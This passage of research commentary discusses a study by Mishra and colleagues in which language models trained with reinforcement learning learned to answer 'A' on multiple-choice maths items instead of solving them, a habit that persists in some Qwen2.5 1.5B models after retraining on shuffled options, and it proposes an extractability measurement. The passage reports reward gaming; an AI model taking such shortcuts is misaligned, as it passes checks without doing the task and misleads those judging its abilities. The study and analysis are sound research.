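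The order of training may also have favoured the letter. In the first stage, the models answered with a letter alone, and in the second they gave the letter before any reasoning. Picking A was equally easy at every stage, but solving a maths problem is much harder without writing out the steps. By the time the models could reason before answering, some may already have learned to pick A. Mishra and colleagues didn't report a comparison with models that reasoned from the start.

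Further training on shuffled options did not always remove the habit of choosing A. After 200 more steps, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions.

Mishra and colleagues do not report measuring how extractable each explanation was before training. A brief search found no reinforcement learning study from 2025 or 2026 that first measured extractability and then trained a language model on a reward with two explanations. The 2023 paper on reinforcement learning and extractable features measured description lengths for GPT-2, but its features were simple properties of a text rather than broad dispositions. For position and maths, researchers could easily make a comparable measurement by training each model on shuffled options and counting how many labelled questions it needs before it predicts the correct letter. They could then check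 whether the models that need the most questions are the ones that learn to pick A.
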